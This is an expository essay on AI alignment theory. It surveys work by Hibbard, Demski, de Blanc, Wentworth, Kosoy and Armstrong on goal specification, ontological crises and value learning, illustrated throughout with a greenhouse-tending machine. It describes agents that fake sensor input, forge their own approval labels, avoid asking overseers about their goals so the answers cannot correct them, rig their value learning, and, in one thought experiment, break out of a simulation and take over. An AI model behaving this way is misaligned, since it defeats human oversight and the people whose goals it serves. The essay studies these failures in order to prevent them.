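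The agent never observes *s* directly, and an agent that must learn about its world starts without a list of possible states. Hibbard solves this problem in *Model-based Utility Functions* by calculating utility in two steps. First, the agent infers a model of the environment from its history. Then it applies the utility function to the internal states of that model.

The model is a program *q* that may make random choices. The agent picks the program that best combines a good fit to the history *h* with a short length ℓ(*q*):

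$$\hat q=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

As this program runs, it passes through a sequence of internal states *z*, such as the changing condition of the plants. Many such sequences could have produced the same history, so the agent averages over them:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\hat q)\,u_{\hat q}(h,z)$$

Bayes' theorem supplies the weights. Writing *o* for the observations in *h* and *a* for the actions,

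$$P(z\mid h,\hat q)=\frac{P(o\mid z,a,\hat q)\,P(z\mid a,\hat q)}{P(o\mid a,\hat q)}$$

The agent then plans in the usual way, with the model predicting its observations and this *u* scoring each lengthened history.

In the greenhouse, a state scores 1 if the plants are thriving and 0 otherwise, so *u*(*h*) is the probability that they are thriving. Suppose regular watering makes that probability 0.9. A clear picture of healthy plants is 19 times as likely if they are thriving as if they aren't, so seeing one raises the probability to about 0.99. If the machine instead hangs up the photograph and stops watering, the probability is only 0.05. The camera will show ripe tomatoes whether the plants are alive or dead, so the picture is no evidence that they are thriving, and *u*(*h*) stays at 0.05.

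Hibbard says that an agent of this kind avoids delusion because it needs accurate estimates of the state. In one of his two examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it leaves its view alone, it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. Overwriting the view would lower that average to 0.5, so the agent doesn't do it. The outcome is the same in the other example, which involves a variable that the agent can't see but can infer.

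These agents earn their score by guessing, so information helps them directly, whereas a gardening machine benefits from a clear view only if it can act on what it sees. Its expected score before it looks is 0.9, and looking alone doesn't change that average. But if it sees blight, it can treat it. Hibbard mentions an exception: in an environment without randomness, an agent with a perfect model no longer needs to observe. This exception seems fairly harmless, since an agent that can tend tomatoes perfectly without observing them still produces tomatoes.

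Hibbard analyzes particular examples and offers no proof for a broad class of agents. His method also requires the designers to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. They write a specification such as "John Smith is healthy", and Hibbard assumes an algorithm that finds the matching parts of the model. The specification might match nothing, or several things. "Ripe tomatoes" could match the part of the model that represents the camera's picture. Everitt and Hutter point out that the model's states may also be opaque to the designers, as in a neural network. Scoring states isn't enough to rule out delusion, because the sensors are part of the world too. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the state includes whatever the agent has done to its reward signal, so a badly chosen function of the state could reward tampering.

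Taylor et al. (2016) sketched a way to define a goal without reading the model. A person puts a sandwich in a room while the system watches, and the system notes which state *G* it believes the world is in. It then scores any other state *s* by its distance from *G*:

$$U(s)=-\lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(G)\rVert_2$$

φ reduces a complicated state to a few numbers. If the system chooses φ so that these numbers predict future observations, a real sandwich should score better than a printed picture of one, because moving the camera would expose the picture. But a virtual world could supply the right view for every camera movement. The system would then predict the same observations with or without a sandwich, and φ might give both states the same numbers. Taylor et al. suggest requiring φ to change slowly over time. The moment just before the system enters the virtual world is easy to tell apart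 from a room with a sandwich, and φ could not jump from the numbers for one to the numbers for the other in a single step. They regard the idea as worth exploring but have not formalized or tested it.

### Teaching the goal by example

If designers can't write the goal down, they may be able to teach it. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares three ways to teach a goal, using the example of a system meant to build bridges.

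**A classifier on observations** learns to distinguish recordings of successful bridge-building from all others, and its output becomes the system's goal. The designers no longer have to describe a bridge in code, but the system can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add recordings of someone placing a television in front of the camera and label them as failures. This blocks only the tricks they have thought of, and the system may keep learning and find others after the classifier has stopped changing.

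Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a toy problem in which the training data can't reveal this weakness. The goal is for one of the hidden variables that describe the environment, *E*₁, to equal 1. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that the variables through which it could interfere with its reward stay at zero. The reward then always equals *E*₁, so an agent that pursues *E*₁ and an agent that pursues the reward do equally well. Once the designers lift the restriction, the agent has easier ways to get reward that don't require *E*₁ to equal 1. A second signal that reports tampering would help only until the agent could interfere with that signal too.

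**A classifier on model states** avoids much of this. The system first learns a model of the world purely to make good predictions. The designers then train a classifier that takes the state of that model as input. If the system thinks of a kind of fake that no training example covered, it can still reject the plan because nobody builds a bridge in it. This method can also handle a change of world-model, because the system can retrain the classifier on the old examples.

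A reader of Demski's essay objected that a certain pattern of sensor data is also a physical event, so a classifier on model states might still learn that pattern as the goal. This is true, but negative examples help. If the designers show the system a video of a bridge and label it a failure, that label contradicts the hypothesis that the goal is about pictures. Demski identifies another hypothesis that no such example can rule out.

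### The goal of being labelled a success

To train the machine, the gardener inspects the greenhouse on many occasions and records each as good or bad. Two hypotheses about what she is teaching are:

- **The intended goal:** a situation is good if the plants are thriving.
- **The labelling-process hypothesis:** a situation is good if the gardener recorded it as a good example for this machine.

The labelling-process hypothesis is about the marks the gardener actually entered, not what she would say if she were better informed or were asked about other situations. The machine can state the hypothesis in terms of its world-model because the gardener and her records are part of the world.

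The labelling-process hypothesis predicts a "good" label exactly where the gardener recorded "good", so it gets all *n* examples right. If she made *k* mistakes, the intended goal gets *n* − *k* right. The labelling-process hypothesis therefore fits at least as well, and its advantage grows with every mistake.

Adding another example doesn't rule out the labelling-process hypothesis, because that hypothesis also correctly predicts the new label in the record. To refute it, the gardener would have to give an example a label that she did not give it and, as Demski remarks, nobody can label an example as both positive and negative.

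The following table applies three hypotheses to eight greenhouse cases. The second column gives the gardener's label, and the columns after it give the result under each hypothesis.

| Case | Label | The camera shows ripe tomatoes | The plants are thriving | The record contains a "good" mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Healthy plants, inspected | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 2. Dead plants in clear view | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
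| 3. Dead plants behind a photograph; the gardener looks behind it | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad |
| 4. Ripe fruit but rotting roots, which she overlooks | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| 5. Healthy plants that nobody inspects | None | Good | Good | Bad |
| 6. Dead plants; the machine enters a "good" mark itself | None | Bad | Bad | Good |
| 7. Imagined: healthy plants in a world without people | Good | Good | Good | Bad |
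| 8. Imagined: dead plants and a deceived gardener who enters a "good" mark | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |

Cases 1 to 4 are ordinary training examples. Negative examples help rule out wrong hypotheses, as case 3 does with the hypothesis about the camera. Case 4 counts against the intended goal because the gardener made a mistake, so only the labelling-process hypothesis fits all four. In cases 5 and 6, a machine that adopted this hypothesis would assign no value to healthy plants that nobody recorded, and it would prefer dead plants with a forged mark.

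The argument shows that labels can't exclude this hypothesis, but whether a learner adopts it also depends on how plausible the learner finds each hypothesis to begin with. Suppose the learner favours short hypotheses, as AIXI favours short programs, and the intended goal allows for one mislabelled example in a hundred. After 1,000 labels with ten mistakes, the labels favour the labelling-process hypothesis by a factor of about 2⁸¹, so the intended goal would need a description at least 81 bits shorter to remain ahead. If there are no mistakes and the intended goal doesn't allow for any, both hypotheses fit the labels equally well, and the learner favours the one with the shorter description.

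It isn't clear which description would be shorter. Thriving plants are a regular feature of the world that any good model must represent, while the labelling-process hypothesis has to pick out one person and one set of records. But a mark in a file may be much easier to define precisely than a healthy plant. A reader of the essay hoped that more human-like concepts and a better understanding of reference would be enough to favour the intended goal. Demski shares the intuition that there should be some way to tell the system what mistake it is making, but thinks fixing such failures requires changing how the system gets feedback.

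Another reader wondered whether this was just overfitting, as when a system that learns the piano in a green room concludes that playing the piano requires a green room. The teacher can correct that error by moving the piano to a blue room. She can't use the same method here, because every labelled example she could provide has been labelled by someone. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a parallel argument about reward. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, an agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute that.

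### Imagined worlds without labellers

The last of Demski's three methods is **human judgement of hypotheses**. The system still learns a world-model and a goal defined on that model's states, but people also give feedback on its candidate goals, and the system tries to predict this feedback when choosing between them. The method resembles approval-directed agents, which rely on human judgement of individual actions. Demski isn't sure exactly how the method should work, but suggests asking people to classify made-up examples, including some from worlds where nobody is evaluating anything.

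In Case 7, for example, the gardener judges the imagined greenhouse to be good although it contains no gardener and no records. The intended goal gives the same judgement, while the labelling-process hypothesis gives the wrong one.

The imagined cases should include labellers who make mistakes or fall for tricks, as well as worlds without people. Otherwise, a machine could adopt a mixed rule that goes by the record where there is one and by the condition of the plants everywhere else. This rule fits cases 1 to 4 and case 7. Case 8 refutes it, because the record in the imagined world is wrong and the real gardener can see from outside that the plants are dead.

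Even then, the gardener answers questions about imagined worlds in the real one, so the answers would all fit a hypothesis that calls a situation good if its description is marked "good" in the real training room. To rule out this hypothesis, the designers have to make the classifier judge each situation only by what that situation contains, so that it can't consult the real records when it scores an imaginary greenhouse. The classifier could still memorize the answers, but a preference for simple rules makes this less likely because memorizing requires a long list of exceptions.

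The biggest drawback is the need for translation. The machine's hypotheses are about states of a model it has learned, and the gardener can judge an imagined state only if the machine can describe it in terms she understands. Demski calls this problem a Pandora's box of its own. If the machine shows her a picture of the imagined greenhouse, she may approve of the picture without noticing that the roots are rotting in the underlying state, and the machine will learn from her answer as if she had seen the whole state.

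## Keeping a goal when the model of the world is replaced

The theorem about realistic agents concerns goals defined on histories of actions and percepts. The form of a history does not change as the agent learns, so these goals always remain defined. A goal defined on the states of a learned model may become undefined if the agent later switches to a better model with different states.

De Blanc (2011) named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An *ontology* here is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goal refers to things that its new model doesn't contain. His example is an agent that knows classical physics, defines temperature by the motion of atoms, and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may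 not appear at all. After switching to that model, the agent predicts the world better but can't tell which outcomes it wants.

An agent that scores only its percepts, like AIXI, can replace its model of the world without having to redefine its goal. De Blanc rejects this approach because people build agents to change the environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

### Translating the old goal

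De Blanc's procedure works on *finite state models*, which have a finite list of hidden states. At each step, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the agent's action, then produces an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Each action *x* has a matrix *T*ˣ of transition probabilities, and a single matrix *A* holds the observation probabilities for all actions. Each column of these matrices belongs to one state. The old model and its replacement use the same actions and observations.

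Write 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. It also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Once it has φ, it carries the old utilities over by averaging:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

If "alive" is worth 1 and "dead" is worth 0, a new state that counts as "alive" with probability 0.7 and as "dead" with probability 0.3 is worth 0.7.

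A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as the new model itself, and the same should hold in reverse. The two models should also predict similar observations. The procedure therefore chooses the maps that minimize

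$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

*D* compares two matrices column by column and adds up the results. For a column *p* of the first matrix and the matching column *q* of the second, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). This is zero if the columns agree and infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

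None of this depends on the names of the states. De Blanc wanted the translation to depend only on the models' structure, and to be nearly exact when their structures are nearly the same.

He tested the procedure on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its old model has four positions, and it then learns that there are five. A simple search program, which started from random maps and made small improvements, got stuck at several different answers. The best of ten runs matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope.

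De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. By his figures, this holds for the ends, but the middle position comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The loss is harmless here because the goal doesn't involve the middle. The example is also easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal, so the observation terms alone can match the right-hand ends. A goal about something the agent can't see would be a harder test.

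### When two greenhouse states become four

The greenhouse machine's old model has two states, alive and dead, worth 1 and 0. The camera shows green if the plants are alive and brown if they are dead. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the machine can only wait, and waiting changes nothing in either model.

The machine then learns that tomato plants can be bushes or vines, so its new model has four states: live bushes, live vines, dead bushes and dead vines. The observations match exactly if both live states translate to "alive" and both dead ones to "dead". This translation still loses information, because the old model doesn't distinguish bushes from vines. In the new model, live bushes are certain to remain live bushes, but if they are translated into the old model and back, they have only a one-half chance of still being bushes. The loss is ln 2 for each of the four states, or about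 2.77 in total, and no other translation has a smaller loss. The new utilities are 1 for both live states and 0 for both dead ones, which is what the gardener would want.

The result is much worse if the new model instead distinguishes a clear lens from a lens with a photograph of ripe tomatoes in front of it. The four states are live or dead plants, with or without the photograph. The intended translation sends dead plants behind the photograph to "dead". This has an infinite cost, because the camera shows green in this state, but dead plants always look brown in the old model. The lowest-cost translation sends all three states with a green picture to "alive", at a cost of 3 ln 3, or about 3.30, so dead plants behind the photograph are worth 1. Allowing the old model a one-in-a-hundred chance that dead plants look green wouldn't fix this, because the intended translation would still have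 a cost of about 8.

The last example uses bushes and vines again, but the camera is broken and shows the same dark picture in every state. In the old model, "alive" and "dead" now differ only in name. There are six ways to choose which two of the four new states count as alive, and all six tie at 2.77. One of them gives full utility only to dead bushes and dead vines.

| What the new model adds | What the camera shows | Lowest cost | Utilities after translation |
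|---|---|---|---|
| Bushes and vines | Green if alive, brown if dead | 2.77 | Live plants 1, dead plants 0 |
| A photograph in front of the lens | Green if alive or covered, otherwise brown | 3.30 | Live plants 1, dead plants behind the photograph 1, dead plants in view 0 |
| Bushes and vines | Always dark | 2.77, for six translations | Any two of the four states 1, the others 0 |

Real plants respond to water only while they are alive, so a fuller model would have fewer exact ties. The photograph is a more serious problem because the procedure matches states by how they behave and what they look like, and a good fake resembles the real thing in both respects. If an agent used this procedure during an ontological crisis, its goal could change from being about plants to being about pictures.

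De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, different time steps and new sensors. He also suggests that, before switching the agent on, its designers translate the goal into every ontology it might adopt. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, but it would inherit any bad translation.

### Going back to the examples

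*Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a classifier on model states, which gives the machine another way to keep its goal when its model is replaced. The machine can retrain the classifier on the old examples, using the new model to work out what state of the world each recording shows and keeping the gardener's original labels.

This method uses evidence that de Blanc's procedure does not use. If the gardener once looked behind the photograph and recorded "bad", that label is evidence that the new classifier should give that state a low score. Labels from before the camera broke would also determine which states count as alive.

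However, the old examples may not cover a distinction that appears only in the new model. If the machine discovers a virus that makes tomatoes poisonous without changing how they look, and the gardener had never heard of it, the machine can't tell from her labels that she would care. Repeated retraining on the old labels also can't rule out the labelling-process hypothesis, on which "good" just means "recorded as good", because that hypothesis fits them as well as it did before.

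### Values that depend on someone else's model

The same difficulty arises between two agents that have different models at the same time. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) treats a person as an ideal agent who maximizes expected utility under a causal model of the world. Most variables in that model are *latent*, meaning the person infers them instead of observing them. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent, since the eyes only receive light.

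People care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone who will never find out what happened to a friend who disappeared ten years ago may still hope that the friend is living happily. But the variables are part of the person's model and may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. It isn't clear what a machine should do for this person if there are no ghosts.

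The *pointers problem* is the problem of finding which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and of defining "correspond". A machine that plans with the person's model may predict badly, but if it plans with its own, better model, the person's utility function may be undefined in that model. Wentworth expects that many variables have counterparts. For example, trees are a pattern that recurs all over the world, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others.

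Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem. If she ranks pictures of possible worlds, the pictures can leave out what matters to her, like the rotting roots in the greenhouse, and a machine that learns from her rankings may come to prefer massacres that stay out of the news. If she ranks the machine's actions instead, she has to predict their effects with her own model, which may not be able to represent them. The machine also can't learn from her choices how much she values people whom those choices can't affect.

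Even if a very capable machine understands what people mean in plain English, its designers still have to make it pursue what it understands. A machine whose goal is to get its user to press a button may know exactly what kind of power plant she has in mind and still give her one with dangers that she won't notice until she has pressed it. Some readers of the essay, who thought that understanding would solve the problem, answer that this is a separate problem of motivation. They have a point, but a training signal that motivates the machine to pursue the right thing still has to distinguish that thing from others.

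Another response is that a machine shouldn't use a general rule to decide what happens to a concept like "ghost". People often revise their concepts, and on this view the machine should learn how they would want to handle such cases. That seems right for ghosts, but it doesn't explain how to find the counterparts of ordinary concepts in the new model. Forum posts on open problems in alignment were still citing Wentworth's essay in August 2026.

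Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents, thinks the pointers problem is very similar to the one de Blanc described. De Blanc used finite state models and a single agent that changes its model of the world, while Wentworth used causal networks and a translation from the user's model to the machine's. Kosoy thinks the missing ingredient is that the user also learns. The user's model is then better understood as a starting point that allows for many possible worlds, and the user's utility function has to make sense in all of them.

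*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) outlines a way to arrange this, called *hidden rewards*. The designers define the reward on a simple ontology that deliberately leaves much about the world unspecified. Every detailed hypothesis the agent can consider must come with a map from its states to that ontology. The agent scores detailed states through the map, as in de Blanc's formula, but it never has to search for a translation after a crisis.

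In the greenhouse, the simple ontology could contain "alive" and "dead" without specifying what the camera shows for either. A hypothesis in which dead plants sit behind a photograph could then map that state to "dead" without contradiction. But another hypothesis could map the same state to "alive" and predict the same pictures, so the agent can't use observations to choose between them and has to rely on its prior. Kosoy notes that learning is harder when rewards are hidden than when they are visible, and that ruling out traps isn't enough to guarantee learning.

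### Goals about computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, object to letting each hypothesis supply its own map from physics to the things the agent values, because such a map gives some absurd hypotheses short descriptions. Once a hypothesis contains a definition of paperclips, it takes little extra code to add that a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red. Kosoy and Appel avoid these maps by defining goals over computations.

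On this view, a physical process matters because of the computations it carries out. An agent that cares only about its own experiences cares about runs of its own program on various inputs. An agent that wants diamonds cares about computations that simulate the physics it uses to define diamonds, and a real diamond carries out such a computation just by existing.

The theory has three main ingredients:

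- A *computational universe* γ assigns an output to every program in some finite collection. Γ is the set of all such assignments, including wrong ones, because the agent doesn't know every program's output in advance.
- A *physicalist hypothesis* consists of a set Φ of physical states and a joint belief about Γ and Φ. Different hypotheses can use completely different sets Φ.
- The *bridge transform* turns this joint belief into a belief about which computations the physical world carries out. It represents them by a set α of computational universes that are all compatible with what happens physically. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the world runs that program.

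The agent's *loss function*, which measures how bad an outcome is, depends only on γ and α. Both are about programs, so the loss function still applies if the agent replaces a model of the world based on atoms with one based on quantum fields.

A toy case with one program, whose output is 0 or 1, illustrates the bridge transform. Suppose a lamp lights up exactly when the output is 1, so the physical world depends on the output. If the lamp is off, α can contain only the universe in which the output is 0, so the world runs the program. Now suppose the lamp is always off. The dark lamp is then compatible with either output, so α can contain both universes, and the world need not be running the program.

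This works only if the agent represents its uncertainty about the output as a set of probability distributions with no ranking among them. The theory takes this kind of belief from *infra-Bayesianism*, in which the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. With a single distribution, the bridge transform implies that the world runs more or less every program all the time. For example, an agent that is certain of one output can't treat the other as compatible with the dark lamp.

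The agent evaluates a policy π by its worst expected loss:

$$L(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(\gamma,\alpha)\big]$$

Here θ ranges over everything the transformed belief allows, provided the agent's program follows π wherever the world actually runs it on real memories.

Kosoy and Appel proved basic mathematical properties of the bridge transform. They did not have improved regret bounds (limits on how much the agent loses while it learns), and they called their rule for evaluating policies tentative. Szűcs later applied the theory to quantum mechanics in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, with further examples and theorems, but still described the framework as somewhat tentative.

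The original theory also required that running more computations never makes things worse, a rule called the *monotonicity principle*. Without it, an agent that wanted a program not to run would assume that the program runs, whatever the agent did, because the bridge transform always allows for that possibility. In the case of the lamp that is always off, for example, α can contain both universes or only one. The principle implies, roughly, that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome and that adding another world can never be bad, however much its inhabitants suffer. Many people would disagree, and when a reader asked how the theory could then describe human beings, Kosoy replied that she didn't know.

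*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the requirement. Its *conservative bridge transform* starts from the possibilities in which the world runs as few computations as the hypothesis permits. For the lamp that is always off, it keeps the set with both universes and drops the smaller ones, so an agent can prefer that a program not run. Ogren proves that the result is always a consistent belief about computations, and that applying the transform again changes nothing. These theorems show that the new definition is coherent, but not that an agent using it would learn or act well.

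Under physicalism, the goal stays defined when the physics changes, but someone still has to express it as a set of computations. The goal of thriving tomatoes might be expressed as a program that simulates how tomato plants grow. A sufficiently detailed simulation on a computer would run the same program, and Ogren makes clear that it doesn't matter to a physicalist agent whether a brain or a supercomputer does the computing. Simulated tomatoes that the gardener can't eat could therefore satisfy her goal. To exclude them, the goal would have to include computations that involve real meals, and identifying those computations is the pointers problem again.

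### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposal for avoiding a handwritten goal is *Physicalist Superimitation*, earlier called PreDCA. The machine would infer its user's goal from the user as a computation, and then pursue that goal better than the user could. For each hypothesis about the universe, the proposal prescribes these steps:

1. Find all the agents among the computations that the universe runs.
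2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

The machine then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over all remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user it found in each.

Finding agents requires a measure of how agent-like a computation is. Kosoy's proposed measure gives a computation a high score if it performs very well under some utility function and prior, but subtracts points if these take long to describe. The greenhouse pump perfectly meets the standard "do whatever this pump does", but describing that standard takes about as much code as describing the pump, so it adds almost nothing to the pump's score.

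The machine would identify the user by looking for an agent that it influences, and that influences it, quickly and directly when it starts up. The gardener reads its screen, and it watches her through its camera. It would infer her goal only from the agent she was before it began to influence her, so it would have no incentive to change her wishes. Because the theory treats her as a program, the machine could still consider what she would have done in situations that never arose.

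Kosoy has not proved that the machine would serve its user. She hopes to show that it would maximize the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs, updated on any further evidence the machine has. Her argument relies on an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. Even if the conjecture is true, it may not apply, because nobody knows whether humans are physicalist agents in the required sense.

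Inferring the utility function is also an open problem. If an ideal agent never takes a certain action, one can set the utility of everything after that action to zero, and the same behaviour remains optimal. This disproves Kosoy's original conjecture that, given the prior, an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. She thinks other versions of the conjecture may be true.

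In 2023, Kosoy described Physicalist Superimitation as an informal model, the first of three stages before any implementation. The second stage would be a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions. Around the end of 2024, she called the monotonicity problem by far the biggest issue with the framework, and therefore with Physicalist Superimitation. Ogren's April 2025 definitions address that problem but don't supply the missing theorem about inferring the user's goal.

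## Goals that have to be learned from someone else

Physicalist Superimitation would infer the gardener's goal from the person she was before the machine could influence her. In most other proposals, the machine learns from her while it works, so its actions affect what it learns.

Demski calls this the *hard problem of wireheading*. In the easy problem, the designers already have the utility function, and an observation-utility agent solves it by scoring plans with that function. In the hard problem, the agent has to learn the function from a person it can influence. Some part of the design must then define how much the person likes a plan, and *Stable Pointers to Value II* warns that an agent can usually manipulate whatever that part measures.

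Daniel Dewey suggested that an observation-utility agent could be uncertain about its utility function and learn more about it over time. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the rule for choosing an action like this:

$$\arg\max_a\sum_w P(w\mid e,a)\sum_u u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here *e* is the evidence so far, *w* is a possible world, and *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct utility function. The agent scores each world with all the candidate functions, weighted by how likely each is to be correct given what happens in that world.

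A machine that is uncertain what the gardener wants has a reason to ask her. But if the designers let her answers set the weights, the machine can gain by talking her into saying "cacti" when cacti are easier to grow, because the weight then moves to cacti. Demski concludes that adding uncertainty doesn't seem to be enough, or at least that it isn't obvious how to set it up.

### An agent that would rather not ask

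In Armstrong's example, an agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, so it gives each goal a weight of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is right before it acts.

Suppose the designers mistakenly use today's weights to score every future. If the agent asks, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one cake, which scores 0.5. The other half of the time it will cause three deaths, which scores 1.5. Asking therefore scores 1 on average. If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Like a realistic agent that switches off its own learning, it judges its later self by its present goal.

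Armstrong's rule avoids this mistake because it scores each future with the weights that apply in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

The rule fails, however, if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts the answer will be "cake". If it asks, the result is one cake and a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, the weights stay at one half each and three deaths still score 1.5, so the agent chooses not to ask.

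If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. It would then give up one of the three cakes to hear the answer, even though two cakes are worse than three by the cake goal and no better by the death goal.

To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action change the expected weight of any utility function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))$$

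He calls this *conservation of expected ethics*. Beliefs obey a similar law. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will make them more confident of rain should already be more confident today. The agent can still learn, since an answer may move the weight of cake from one half to 0 or 1. But if it already knows that the answer will be "cake", the weight must already be 1, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

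Even this condition leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects to choose the easy option and score 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the *hard* option is the right one. Listening would lower its expected score to 1, so it refuses to listen. The condition doesn't rule this out, because cake and death each keep an expected weight of one half. Armstrong therefore requires the same equality given any fact *h*, such as "death is easy":

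$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

An agent that satisfies both the scoring rule and this condition has no motive to steer its own value learning. Armstrong doesn't know how to build one, and he suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Discovering a goal or choosing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study the same problem with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can earn a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor, so it would do better if the answer were "banker". Whether it can arrange that depends on what it believes about its parents:

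| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents' answers are independent, and each is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

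A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the goal it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment settles the goal and the agent's history only provides evidence about the environment:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

*R* is a reward function, *h* a complete history and μ an environment. When the parents are known to agree, asking either one tells the child which world it lives in. When their answers are independent, the mother might favour banking and the father medicine. In that world, the formula would have to make banking certainly correct to match the mother's answer and certainly incorrect to match the father's. No assignment of probabilities can do both, so the child is partly choosing its goal.

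Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that an unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough.

A chess example shows what can go wrong otherwise. A coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent's goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it will play one colour but aim for the other to win. The goal will be a win for White with probability one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

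An environment in this model specifies how the world responds to every possible sequence of actions, so it includes how the gardener would answer a neutral question even if the machine never asks one. Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual method to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers might, for instance, define the goal as what the gardener would have said if the machine had left her alone. They would still have to choose the imagined situation well. If she later learns that a virus makes some tomatoes poisonous, the designers will probably want the goal to reflect that, even if she learned it from the machine.

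### A copy inside the goal

Demski constructed a case in which an agent can influence its goal even though the goal is a fixed mathematical fact:

1. Designers build an AI that is to do whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. This verdict is the agent's utility function.
2. The agent can't simulate the society in full, so it has to estimate the verdict by reasoning about what the society would do. It is *logically uncertain*, meaning that it lacks computing power rather than observations.
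3. The imaginary people realize that they are part of a thought experiment whose purpose is to make decisions about the real world. They build a simulation of the real world to see what their decisions would lead to.
4. That simulation contains an exact copy of the agent, which runs the same program and makes the same choices.
5. The copy is able to break out of the simulation and take control of the society's decisions.

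The agent can now reason that if it decides to take over, its copy will decide the same. The copy can then make the society choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. This resembles an agent rewriting its scoring module, although no file in the real world has changed.

The definition of an uninfluenceable process doesn't cover this case. It assumes that the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in don't depend on its policy, whereas here the verdict depends on what the agent decides.

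The designers could try to make sure the imaginary society never builds such a simulation. Demski objects that an AI's safety shouldn't depend on assumptions about what people will do, if a better design can avoid those assumptions.

### Ignoring one's influence on the goal

As a remedy, Demski proposes that the agent ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of the goal and count only their effects on the real world.

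Suppose the greenhouse machine serves such a society. It assigns probability 0.9 to the society choosing thriving tomatoes if left alone, and 0.1 to it choosing permanently lit lamps. The machine can score 0.8 by tending tomatoes if they are the goal, and 1 by leaving the lamps on if lit lamps are the goal. If it counts its influence on the society's choice, its best plan is to have its copy impose the lamp goal and then switch the lamps on, which scores 1. If it ignores that influence, the probabilities stay the same, so tending tomatoes has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and switching on the lamps has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. It therefore tends the tomatoes.

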